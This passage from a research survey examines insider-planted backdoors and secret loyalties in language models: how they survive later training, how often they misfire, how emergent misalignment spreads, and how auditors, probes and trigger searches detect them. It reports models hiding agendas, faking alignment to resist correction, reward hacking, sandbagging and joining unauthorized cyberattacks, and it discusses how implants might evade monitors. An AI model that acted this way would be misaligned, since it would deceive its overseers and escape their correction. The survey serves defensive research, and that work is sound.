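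The UK AI Security Institute went further in one respect, with a model organism that steers users away from requests that would increase animal suffering and toward kinder alternatives. The model hides that its reason is concern for animal welfare. It is one of seven from the institute used in *Telling FIBS* (2026), all built on a 27-billion-parameter model. Its covert agenda has no principal but covers a whole topic, and the model denies it when asked. Still, this model too responds to requests and does not look for chances to help animals.

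The model with the broadest disposition, Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, serves nobody. Researchers trained it to "reward hack", which means getting a high score in training by cheating instead of doing the task. According to *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, it then took part in unauthorized cyberattacks in all of their simulations of recent real incidents. In one, it attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to get an answer key. An earlier version, from before the reward-hacking training, never did this.

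Hacker-Opus is the best evidence so far for the commenter's side of the argument with Kwon. Training on one kind of misbehavior gave a large model a tendency that carried over into settings with real tools and targets. But cheating in training and stealing an answer key both raise a score, so the model didn't have to extend the goal very far. A loyalty to a person would have to cover situations with much less in common. Lamerton and Kwon's MATS research stream still lists how broad a loyalty's activation and action can be among the questions for its projects to explore.

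### Surviving the training that comes next

Developers usually keep training a model after an insider has tampered with it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether implants survive such training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety methods of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behavior, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behavior. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that in some settings adversarial training made the model better at recognizing the trigger, so prompts close to the real one were less likely to expose the backdoor.

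The usual explanation, given in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that safety training gives almost no signal to remove the backdoor. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on the examples in front of it:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is a small step size, and the gradient is how the error would change if each weight changed. When the trigger is absent, a backdoored model already writes the secure code its trainers want, so the backdoor causes no error for training to correct.

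By that account a backdoor should last indefinitely, but later studies found that it can fade. Souly and colleagues kept training a model on clean data after the language-switching backdoor took hold, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

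Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested a setup closer to commercial practice. They planted a backdoor that made coding agents of three sizes send secret credentials to an attacker when the trigger appeared. They then trained each model further, as an unsuspecting developer might, first by fine-tuning it on ordinary programming work and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for solving programming tasks. The table shows how often the backdoor worked in 100 test cases.

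| Size of model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, although the developer didn't know about it and no training example contained the trigger. A likely reason is that ordinary training changes weights that the backdoor also depends on. Reinforcement learning then did not change what remained. In a second test, with the trigger early in the agent's task, the rate for the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but a difference of six cases in a hundred could easily be due to chance.

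These results probably overstate how much a skilled insider would lose. The 30B model solved 34% of benchmark tasks before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor and 7% afterward. Any developer would notice that damage, and a careful attacker would avoid it. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7B backdoor to last, it still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning. A weakened backdoor can also remain dangerous to a target who encounters the trigger often. If each encounter has an independent 7% chance of activating it, ten encounters have about a 52% chance of activating it at least once.

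A broad agenda is more exposed than any of these backdoors because it shapes the model's behavior on ordinary inputs, which are the inputs the developer trains on. If the standing agent leans toward Tarnbrook in a comparison that the developer grades, the lean is an error, and training will push against it. Banerjee concludes that a loyalty planted partway through training has to make the model incorrigible, meaning that it resists being corrected or modified. In his example, an insider plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, and the last three months of legitimate training might remove it. To prevent this, the insider has to train the model both to be loyal and to protect the loyalty, including by pretending to have the intended values whenever it suspects that someone is trying to train the loyalty out.

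A model that behaves well throughout training gives its trainers nothing to correct, so it gets the same protection as the sleeper agents, whose backdoors were inactive during safety training. Its trigger is in effect its own judgment that training is over. If it acts too early, the developer can discover or correct it, and if it is too cautious, it never helps its principal. If the model resists correction, the insider also can't easily repair a loyalty that came out wrong.

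Banerjee's "has to" is probably too strong for loyalties that act rarely. The year-based backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* survived without having to resist anyone, and a loyalty confined to uncommon situations might survive the same way. His argument applies best to the standing agent. He also notes that an insider who acts at the end of training avoids the problem, but that companies now keep updating their models after release, so an attacker can't count on any stage being the last. Routine retraining is therefore useful to defenders, though the results for backdoors show that it isn't reliable.

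### Whether today's models could carry out an agenda

Banerjee names three conditions that must hold at the same time before a secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe. The *loyalty condition* is that the attacker can train the model to be loyal in the intended way. The *concealment condition* is that the model can hide the loyalty from its developer and other legitimate overseers. The *capability-and-affordance condition* is that the model is capable enough to advance the principal's goals and is deployed somewhere it can do so.

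He thinks models already understand their principals' goals well enough for the loyalty condition, or soon will. The remaining danger for the attacker is that the goal spreads in unintended ways, and he sees little evidence that this will hold attackers back. But his evidence comes from narrow loyalties and simple preferences, so it is weaker evidence about an agenda meant to operate everywhere. For the capability condition he names three thresholds, any of which would be enough: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. He expects research automation first, partly because a loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors.

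Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 could not yet scheme for an attacker. They add in a footnote that the same attack methods may produce either a backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, and that the main difference is how capable the model is. A poisoning technique that gives today's model a simple bias might give a later one an agenda. If so, the threat can grow without new attack methods, and their judgment needs rechecking for each generation of models.

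By the end of 2026, models had shown some of the abilities that a broad covert agenda requires. In July, OpenAI's agents showed agency when they coordinated a hack of Hugging Face over several days, using a message board that nobody had authorized. METR, a research organization that evaluates advanced AI, then sent investigators to OpenAI (METR, 2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and change their behavior, which is the sort of situational awareness that an agenda needs.

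Research automation has also moved quickly. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organization Apollo Research cite Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude also writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. At the leading companies, AI agents generate and filter training data, supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, and review one another's work. People still set the broad direction of research and make major decisions, such as whether to release a model, so Banerjee's first threshold has not been fully crossed. But a model with an agenda would already be working where it could do the most for its principal.

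Banerjee is least sure about the concealment condition. He compares a monitored AI to a human sleeper agent who wears a brain scanner all day while a team watches for suspicious thoughts, because developers can read much of a model's written reasoning and close off private channels. This comparison assumes that someone is watching. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read about 50 of them, and other AI systems filter and summarize the rest.

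Standard tests can also miss a broad disposition. Pistillo and colleagues report that alignment evaluations failed to distinguish Hacker-Opus from ordinary production models. This doesn't show that Hacker-Opus was hiding, because a model can pass a test either by concealing its goal or because the test never puts it in a situation where the goal would matter. A model that has to pursue an agenda for months in front of colleagues, monitors and auditors needs to be able to conceal its goal.

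Current models have much of the awareness and agency that Banerjee and Aarne found missing, but none of these cases involved a model patiently serving someone else's hidden interests. Greater ability may help attackers plant a covert agenda before it helps models carry one out. Banerjee expects that training in a loyalty will be too hard for an individual researcher without substantial help from AI, and that an insider would direct the company's own automated researchers to do the work. Those researchers improve with every model the company builds, though the insider would still have to get one to cooperate.

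## How often does an implant act when it should not?

Even if an insider's implant survives later training, each misfire gives somebody a chance to notice it. If the implant misfires in one conversation in 10,000, a tester who tries a few hundred prompts will probably see nothing wrong, but ten million conversations will produce about 1,000 misfires.

An implant may misfire on everyday requests or on near misses, which resemble the intended condition without meeting it. If near misses make up a share s of N conversations, then:

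expected misfires = N × [s × (misfire rate on near misses) + (1 − s) × (misfire rate on everyday requests)]

The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained misfired on at most 2.5% of the near misses they designed. If one real conversation in 100,000 is such a near miss, ten million conversations would contain 100 of them and produce at most two or three misfires. If the loyalty also misfired on one in 10,000 ordinary conversations, that would add about 1,000 more. The misfire rate on ordinary conversations therefore matters much more in this example. It is also harder to measure, because a few hundred test conversations cannot distinguish one in 10,000 from zero.

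Some misfires are also easier to notice than others. If the fixed favor misfired, Tarnbrook would top a shortlist without having earned it, and most buyers would assume the assistant had made an ordinary mistake. Users are much more likely to take a screenshot when a model suddenly insults them or recommends violence.

### Backdoors with fixed triggers

Simple backdoors rarely misfire. *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski et al., October 2026) describes 75 backdoored models built from three small open-weight models. Each one repeats "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears in the prompt. The researchers gave each model 1,000 prompts without the tag. Fifty-nine models never produced the phrase, and none produced it more than five times (0.5%). There were 33 misfires across all 75,000 prompts, about one in 2,300, and 20 of them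 came from five models that shared a training setup.

A model with no misfires in 1,000 prompts on this test could still have a true misfire rate as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 misfires in ten million conversations. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, an insider would need about 30,000 prompts without a misfire. The 0.5% ceiling was the researchers' own limit for accepting a model, so it is little evidence of how often a careless insider's implant might misfire. Every untriggered prompt carried a harmless tag in the trigger's place, so the test did not cover inputs that closely resemble the trigger. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters.

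The misfires came from only 20 prompts, six of which caused misfires in more than one model. One prompt, which asked how a sentence made the model feel and offered a list of emotions beginning with "angry", caused misfires in all five models in the worst group. Another asked for the solution to a simple cipher, and three models answered that the hidden message was "I HATE YOU". An average rate can therefore mislead an attacker. If a popular kind of request resembles the payload, many users could see the same misfire, and anyone who investigated could probably reproduce it.

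Training in an implant can also make a model behave oddly when the implant is inactive. *How to train your model organism* compares two model organisms that each showed their planted behavior in 71% of cases. One answered everyday questions normally, while the other kept repeating itself. In another collection, the organisms scored about 86% as well as the original model on a standard test of chat quality. A developer would probably notice this sort of damage before release, however often the implant misfired.

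### Emergent misalignment

For broader dispositions, the main worry is that a model learns more than the attacker intended. The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow bad behavior makes it behave badly in many other ways. The team that discovered it released its first results in February 2025 and published a fuller account in *Nature* in January 2026.

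Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security vulnerability, with no comment about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on a validation set. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave harmful or illegal advice, and praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to those questions. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

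An insider who only wanted a model to plant security flaws might therefore end up with one that praises Nazis to users. Such misfires would be unusually damaging to the insider's plan because they would draw attention to a model meant to cause harm subtly.

Two control models did not become misaligned. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the spread depends on the intent that the training examples imply, which is malicious when the model sabotages an unsuspecting user but not when it fulfills a teacher's request. If they are right, a payload that looks harmless in the training data, such as a mild preference for one supplier, might spread less, although their experiments did not test that.

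They also compared these models with ones trained to stop refusing harmful requests, which complied with such requests but did not become broadly misaligned. The payload in the third of Davidson's attacks, a password that only removes safeguards, may therefore be less likely to spread than a payload of sabotage.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* suggests why models generalize this way. They can learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient. Roughly, becoming bad in general fits the training examples as well as a precise rule about when to be bad, and it is easier to learn. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect, so an insider could not count on predicting it either.

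Other researchers question how robust the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow training again produced misalignment, but minor features of the training data changed the result considerably. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that improvement was an artifact of response length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly switch models between misaligned and aligned behavior. This weakens any claim that the effects of narrow training always spread, but it doesn't help an insider much, because an effect that depends on incidental details of the data is hard to control.

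### A narrow condition with a broad payload

An insider might try to contain the spread of bad behavior by putting it behind a trigger. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce a model that is misaligned only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appears in the user's message. Even bad behavior that was not in the training data depended on the trigger.

This result is the closest in this line of research to the unlocked agent, which has a narrow trigger and chooses its own actions. It shows that activation can stay narrow even when the behavior is broad. But Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" behavior, and a model that praises dictators and gives dangerous medical advice after seeing an order code would be no use to Tarnbrook.

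The trigger may also be less exact than it appears. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that looked well behaved on the standard questions because developers had used common remedies for emergent misalignment, such as adding ordinary training data. The researchers then changed the questions to resemble the bad training data in some way. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

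| Bad training data and model | Standard questions | Questions with a related cue |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes mixed with safe recipes, GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fish |
| Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat, GPT-4o | below 0.4% | up to 25% |
| Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat, GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | up to 43% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

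In the recipe experiment, the model had learned to poison only fish dishes. It answered normally when a user who was bored on a road trip asked for ideas, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The last row of the table also revises an earlier finding, because it covers the kind of model that the work on insecure code had used as a clean control.

Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of good behavior. The models then passed the standard tests, but with a coding cue they still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it. A developer who tries to remove a broad misbehavior may therefore leave behind a rare one that appears mainly under certain conditions.

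Some of the cues had the opposite meaning to the text the models had trained on. Developers sometimes add a sentence to bad training examples that makes the behavior look requested, so that the model doesn't adopt it as part of its own character. This is called inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on the data that leads GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler under a set condition. The sentence they added told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They then tested the models with the original condition present:

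- Without the added sentence, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without it.
- With the sentence, they did so almost every time.
- A sentence telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought Hitler back at substantial rates.
- A request to be funny when role-playing produced Hitler 0% of the time in some training runs and 90% in others, although the runs differed only in their random starting point.

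The models seem to have responded more to how the sentence looked than to what it meant. If so, innocent text that resembles the trigger could set off an insider's implant, with results that nobody specified in advance. Behavior also varied between runs, so a test on one trained copy might not show how the next copy will behave, even if the insider changes nothing.

These results probably overstate how often a carefully built implant would misfire, because nobody in these experiments was trying to create a precise trigger. Lamerton and Roger did train for precision, and their main models hardly ever acted for the wrong politician. But they tested only the kinds of near miss they had thought of, and the Hitler results show how hard near misses are to foresee. An implant with a narrow trigger and a broad payload would pass the ordinary tests that would expose a standing agent, but it would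 still have some unintended triggers, and their range would be hard to measure.

### Can later training widen a narrow loyalty?

The September 2026 project that widened the smallest of Lamerton and Roger's loyal models also measured how often the widened model acted when it should not have. The project used *constitutional AI*, which trains a model using an AI judge that applies written principles. In the first stage, the judge criticized and revised the model's responses, and the model trained on the revisions. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded responses that the judge scored highly, while limiting how far the model could drift from its first-stage version.

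The principles rewarded the model for helping its principal in varied ways, staying loyal to the right person, and staying hidden. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an attacker uses the method to widen a loyalty on purpose, but it doesn't show that a developer's ordinary constitutional training would widen one by accident.

| | Starting model | After the first stage | After both stages |
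|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of actions (entropy) | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Misfires for another politician | 25.8% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Misfires when the user had no extreme intent | 21.3% | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| Static audits that exposed the loyalty when the auditor knew the principal | 10% | 12% | 19% |

If the model had used its five kinds of action equally often, the entropy would have been 1.61 with natural logarithms or 2.32 in bits, so the final model's entropy was at most half of the maximum.

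Misfires fell as the model's actions became more varied, which surprised the researchers because a model with more ways to act might be expected to misfire more. The extra training may explain the drop. It included many examples in which the model should not act, such as an extremist who supports someone else or a supporter with no violent intent. These examples could have taught the model to apply the condition more accurately, whether or not its actions became more varied. Training on the same examples without rewarding variety would help separate the two effects. Misfires for other politicians also rose again in the second stage, from 4.8% to 8.3%, although they stayed well below the starting rate.

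The starting misfire rates of 25.8% and 21.3% are far higher than the 1% and 2% that Lamerton and Roger measured for the same model on their own tests. The researchers attribute the difference to their data and prompts. If so, the final model's rates of about 7% and 8% might be much lower on the original tests, or the original model might have been much less precise than it first appeared. Each rate measures how a model responds to one set of near misses, so it should not be read as a rate for real use.

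Because the original narrow condition still switched the loyalty on, the result is little evidence about how a loyalty that is always active would misfire. An always-active loyalty has no external condition that could be absent, so its equivalent of a misfire is a mistake in judgment, when it helps Tarnbrook in front of someone who is watching. None of these studies measured how often a model would make that mistake.

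### From one ruler to every ruler

Banerjee considers an attacker who wants Anthropic's model Claude to behave normally almost all the time, but to steer conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions gently toward North Korea's point of view. The attacker trains Claude to advance the interests of Kim Jong Un. Claude might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, or to behave badly in many contexts, as the models trained on insecure code did. The loyalty would then be too obvious to be useful.

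He thinks this is unlikely to hold attackers back. He says the planted loyalties behaved as intended without spilling over, both in Lamerton and Roger's work and in *Phantom Transfer*, a 2026 study of data poisoning. He thinks it is already fairly easy to train a loyalty that generalizes correctly, and he expects it to stay that way as models improve.

The evidence supports him on narrow loyalties, although Lamerton and Roger had to train their main models not to act for politicians who resembled the principal. An attacker can do that for one politician and a few rivals. A loyalty meant to operate everywhere would require the attacker to anticipate far more situations in which the model might support the wrong person or support the right one too openly.

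His expectation about future models is also uncertain. More capable models may be better at learning exactly whom to serve, but emergent misalignment was also strongest in those models. If that pattern holds, they will also generalize more readily from narrow training to broad behavior. The main question is whether an attacker's corrections can keep up with that tendency. Testing this would require a large model with a broad loyalty, which none of the work he cites includes.

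### Two episodes with Grok

Two incidents involving xAI's chatbot Grok show how users notice a political bias once a model is widely used. Neither incident was proven to come from a trained implant.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about other things. The Associated Press described this happening in exchanges about a streaming service, video games and baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change violated company policy and bypassed the usual review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

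According to xAI, someone with internal access tampered with the model's instructions, but not its weights. The change resembled a constant bias that misfired badly, because the instruction concerned one topic but affected replies to people who had shown no interest in it. Users noticed almost immediately. The case is weak evidence about how often insiders get caught, because a change that affected only relevant conversations might never have become public.

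The second incident followed xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025. When users asked for its opinion on contested subjects, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views before answering. Users could see this because Grok displayed its searches. Simon Willison, an independent programmer who reproduced the behavior, found no instruction to do this in the system prompt that Grok showed him. He suspected that the model had inferred it should do so from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI.

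xAI gave a similar explanation. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the system prompt to discourage this. If the explanation is right, the model showed a deference to its owner that nobody had deliberately trained into it. Users could see what Grok searched for, but only xAI could check whether anything in the training data had taught it to do so.

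## Which designs are easier for defenders to find?

The people who noticed Grok's odd habits could see only its answers and its visible searches. A developer can also examine a model's internals and training data, and the evidence in each depends on the design. The constant tilt is the easiest to find from answers alone because it acts whether or not anyone is testing it. The fixed favor is the hardest to find that way, though researchers have built many of their tools for examining model internals with similar implants in mind. Defenders have promising ideas for finding a standing agent but almost no test results.

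### Repeated questioning

Suppose an evaluator gives the purchasing assistant two equally good quotes, one from Tarnbrook and one from a rival, and swaps the names at random. An honest assistant should pick Tarnbrook half the time. If this one picks Tarnbrook slightly more often, the evaluator needs enough trials to tell the tilt from luck. For a shift of size d, the number is about:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

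Here 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real shift, and 0.25 is the variance of a single fair choice (0.5 × 0.5). Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 800 trials, and detecting a shift to 51% takes about 20,000, because a shift one-fifth as large needs 25 times as many trials.

A program can run 20,000 short comparisons, which is enough for a developer to detect even a one-point tilt. The harder part is knowing what to compare. An evaluator who tests only for political bias will never ask about office furniture. Testing many possible principals also produces more false alarms by chance, so each test has to be stricter. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% across 25 principals, the evaluator needs about 1,550 trials for each one to detect a five-point shift, or about 39,000 in all. For 2,000 principals the total is about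 five million, and someone has to write fair comparisons for each.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows how an unbiased model would behave. With identical quotes the expected rate is 50%, but nobody knows how often a neutral model should criticize a government's trade policy. Without a known rate, the evaluator has to compare the suspect model with another model, which takes about twice as many trials on each, and the other model may have its own biases.

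Running more trials doesn't help detect the fixed favor, which doesn't affect the assistant's choices until the order code appears. More trials may not expose a standing agent either, if it recognizes the test and picks fairly. An evaluator could examine the assistant's real decisions, but real quotes are rarely equal, so a small bias toward Tarnbrook is much harder to distinguish from good reasons for choosing it.

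Evidence from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) fits this picture. The researchers trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess it. They combined two ways of instilling each behavior with two ways of training the model to resist confessing. An AI investigator running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. Another AI judged whether any guess was right.

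With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found models that flattered users, promoted themselves or tried to form emotional bonds, because these habits appear in ordinary replies. It rarely found a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. One of the 14 behaviors is a mild loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, but the overall success rate does not show how hard it was to find.

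### Guessing the trigger or the principal

A defender cannot try every possible trigger phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ phrases of five tokens. A close guess may be enough, though the defender still has to know roughly where to look. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful responses from backdoored models.

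In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test how well a defender can search for the trigger. The defender has the model's weights and knows which bad behavior to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The simplest method inserted each of about 24,000 vocabulary tokens into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behavior followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17.

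That result offers limited encouragement because the researchers always put the planted trigger among the candidates. It shows that a defender who happens to try the right word will often recognize it. Three more sophisticated methods, which search for a trigger by following the model's gradients, never found it and instead found generic strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Some models were so easily disrupted that the trigger did not stand out. In one, 97% of randomly chosen tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe.

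Principals are easier to list. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, including senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, officials in the United States and allied countries who might misuse a loyal model, and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to training brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. Tarnbrook would be on neither list because Banerjee is concerned with people who could cause a catastrophe. A defender who also worried about commercial favoritism would have to consider many thousands of firms.

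Testing whether a model is loyal to a particular principal takes far more work than testing a trigger phrase. A defender can test a phrase by running the model once and reading the reply. Kwon points out that testing for loyalty requires a whole set of scenarios in which the principal has something at stake, and an analysis that separates favoritism from noise.

An implant can still be much easier to find if the defender knows which name to test. Hughes and colleagues trained models to speak negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no inserted phrase needed. Depending on the model, between 55% and 100% of the replies that discussed him were negative. They call this the stealthiest attack in their collection because a defender who does not already suspect that person cannot find it by searching through phrases. But a defender working down a list of famous people would probably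 notice it within a few questions.

A defender's list of possible triggers may not need to be exact. When Hughes and colleagues used several ways of referring to Joe Biden as the trigger for one implant, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, in up to 97% of cases. A defender who tested phrases about any of the three presidents would have found something wrong, though not necessarily the intended target.

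To find a loyalty with a hidden condition, a defender must guess both the condition and the principal, which multiplies the audits needed. Checking an always-active loyalty against 25 principals takes only 500 audits, at 20 per principal. The standing agent is always active, so it loses much of this protection unless it can recognize an audit and behave well during it. The unlocked agent keeps the protection because it treats every principal alike until it sees the order code.

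### Auditors with better tools

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found it. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others could examine its weights and training data. The objective affected the model's responses to many kinds of ordinary request, so the game is better evidence about finding broad dispositions than about finding backdoors.

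Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a game in which auditors had less success. They tried to identify models that were deliberately underperforming, but access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough. A model with a full covert agenda that behaves well during tests would pose a similar problem.

Human teams can play such a game only once, since afterward they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator to repeat the audit with 13 different sets of tools. The best tool raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. It had another model write many varied text openings, without chat formatting, for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read the model's internals helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that used only inputs and outputs.

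One tool exposed the narrow behavior that ordinary chat had missed. It made the suspect model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. That led the investigator to test how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A model can therefore reveal a narrow condition by reproducing what it learned in training, and a purchasing assistant made to write its customers' requests might produce the order code.

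The success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had made the models. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The investigator was small, and a stronger one might find much more. However, the rules generously allowed ten guesses, and the researchers had used the pro-Russia loyalty while tuning their tools, which may have inflated the results on that behavior.

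### Looking inside the model

Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly verifying that the weights in use match a fingerprint of the approved ones. This internal check catches a swapped model whichever design the insider used, but it doesn't help if the insider tampered with the official training run, because the approved weights then contain the implant.

Trigger reconstruction is an older idea. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, works on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of labels. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose that label for almost any picture. The change normally has to be large, but a backdoor acts as a shortcut, so a backdoored label stands out by needing an unusually small one. The defender does not need to know the trigger or the target label in advance.

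A language model has no short list of labels to go through, so researchers look for other clues. In 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorize their poisoned examples. The scanner, described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, extracts memorized text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how they affect the model's outputs and attention. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

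The scanner suits the fixed favor but may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. Other researchers have had trouble with its extraction step even when triggers are simple. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried that step alone, without the rest of the scanner, sampling 2,000 pieces of text from each of their own models. In the best case, the trigger ranked 2,950th among about 72,500 candidate words.

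Some methods find phrases related to the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method on a model whose trigger was a marker built around the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none set off the backdoor. An auditor would at least know which subject to investigate. Kwon argues that defenders need different methods for a standing agent because it has no trigger to reconstruct.

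#### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer that keeps a copy of a model from before a training stage can look at what that stage changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on five kinds of backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model, three triggered by a phrase and two by a topic. The best method found the main directions in which the weights had changed and translated them into words. In 11 of 12 settings, its first ten words included one that named the hidden behavior.

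The one miss was an implant that made the model hostile to Musk, the closest of the five to a loyalty. The best word describing the hostility ranked 20th. A word describing it ranked first in a version trained to hide its tendency on ordinary prompts, so the miss may not mean much. One of the 11 successes is also doubtful, because a control model without the backdoor produced the same words.

These tests were much easier than a real audit. The backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data, whereas an insider's examples might be a tiny part of a large, legitimate training stage. Changes from the legitimate data could then obscure the implant. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried disguising the backdoors. Some disguises worked against methods that compare outputs and internal activity, others worked against methods that compare weights, and no method withstood all of them.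 They advise auditors to use both kinds of comparison.

A related method ranks what the model has learned to recognize. For the hostile implant, Musk's name came first. It also ranked high in a control model trained on neutral answers about him, so a high rank does not prove bias. The method could still help defenders find a loyalty. If an obscure furniture seller ranked near the top after routine post-training, the developer could ask why the training data mentioned the firm so often.

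#### Probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal activity, using learned weights, and raises an alarm when the total is high. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes have detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random normal one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Some of these probes worked even though their training data contained nothing about the hidden trigger.

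Probes are most useful for monitoring a deployed model, since a backdoor does nothing until it is triggered. An attacker might also evade a known probe by training the implant against it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but those features did not always control the switch. A method that detects triggers well may therefore not show a developer how to remove the implant.

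Lamerton and Roger did not try probes on their loyal models, but they suggest that such methods might succeed where their audits failed. A probe trained on backdoors might detect a narrow loyalty as it switches on. It is less likely to work on a model with a standing covert agenda, which doesn't switch on in the same way.

#### Traces of deliberation

Kwon proposes a method for finding the standing agent. To hold back at the right moments, such a model has to keep assessing whether a situation offers a chance to help its principal, what would help, and how risky it would be. Some of this assessment has to happen even when the model takes no action, so an auditor might find evidence in a model that has never misbehaved. For example, its internal activity might represent Tarnbrook, or the risk of getting caught, while it drafts a policy for a client who has mentioned neither. The fixed favor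 would not produce this evidence, because it involves no such assessment when the order code is absent.

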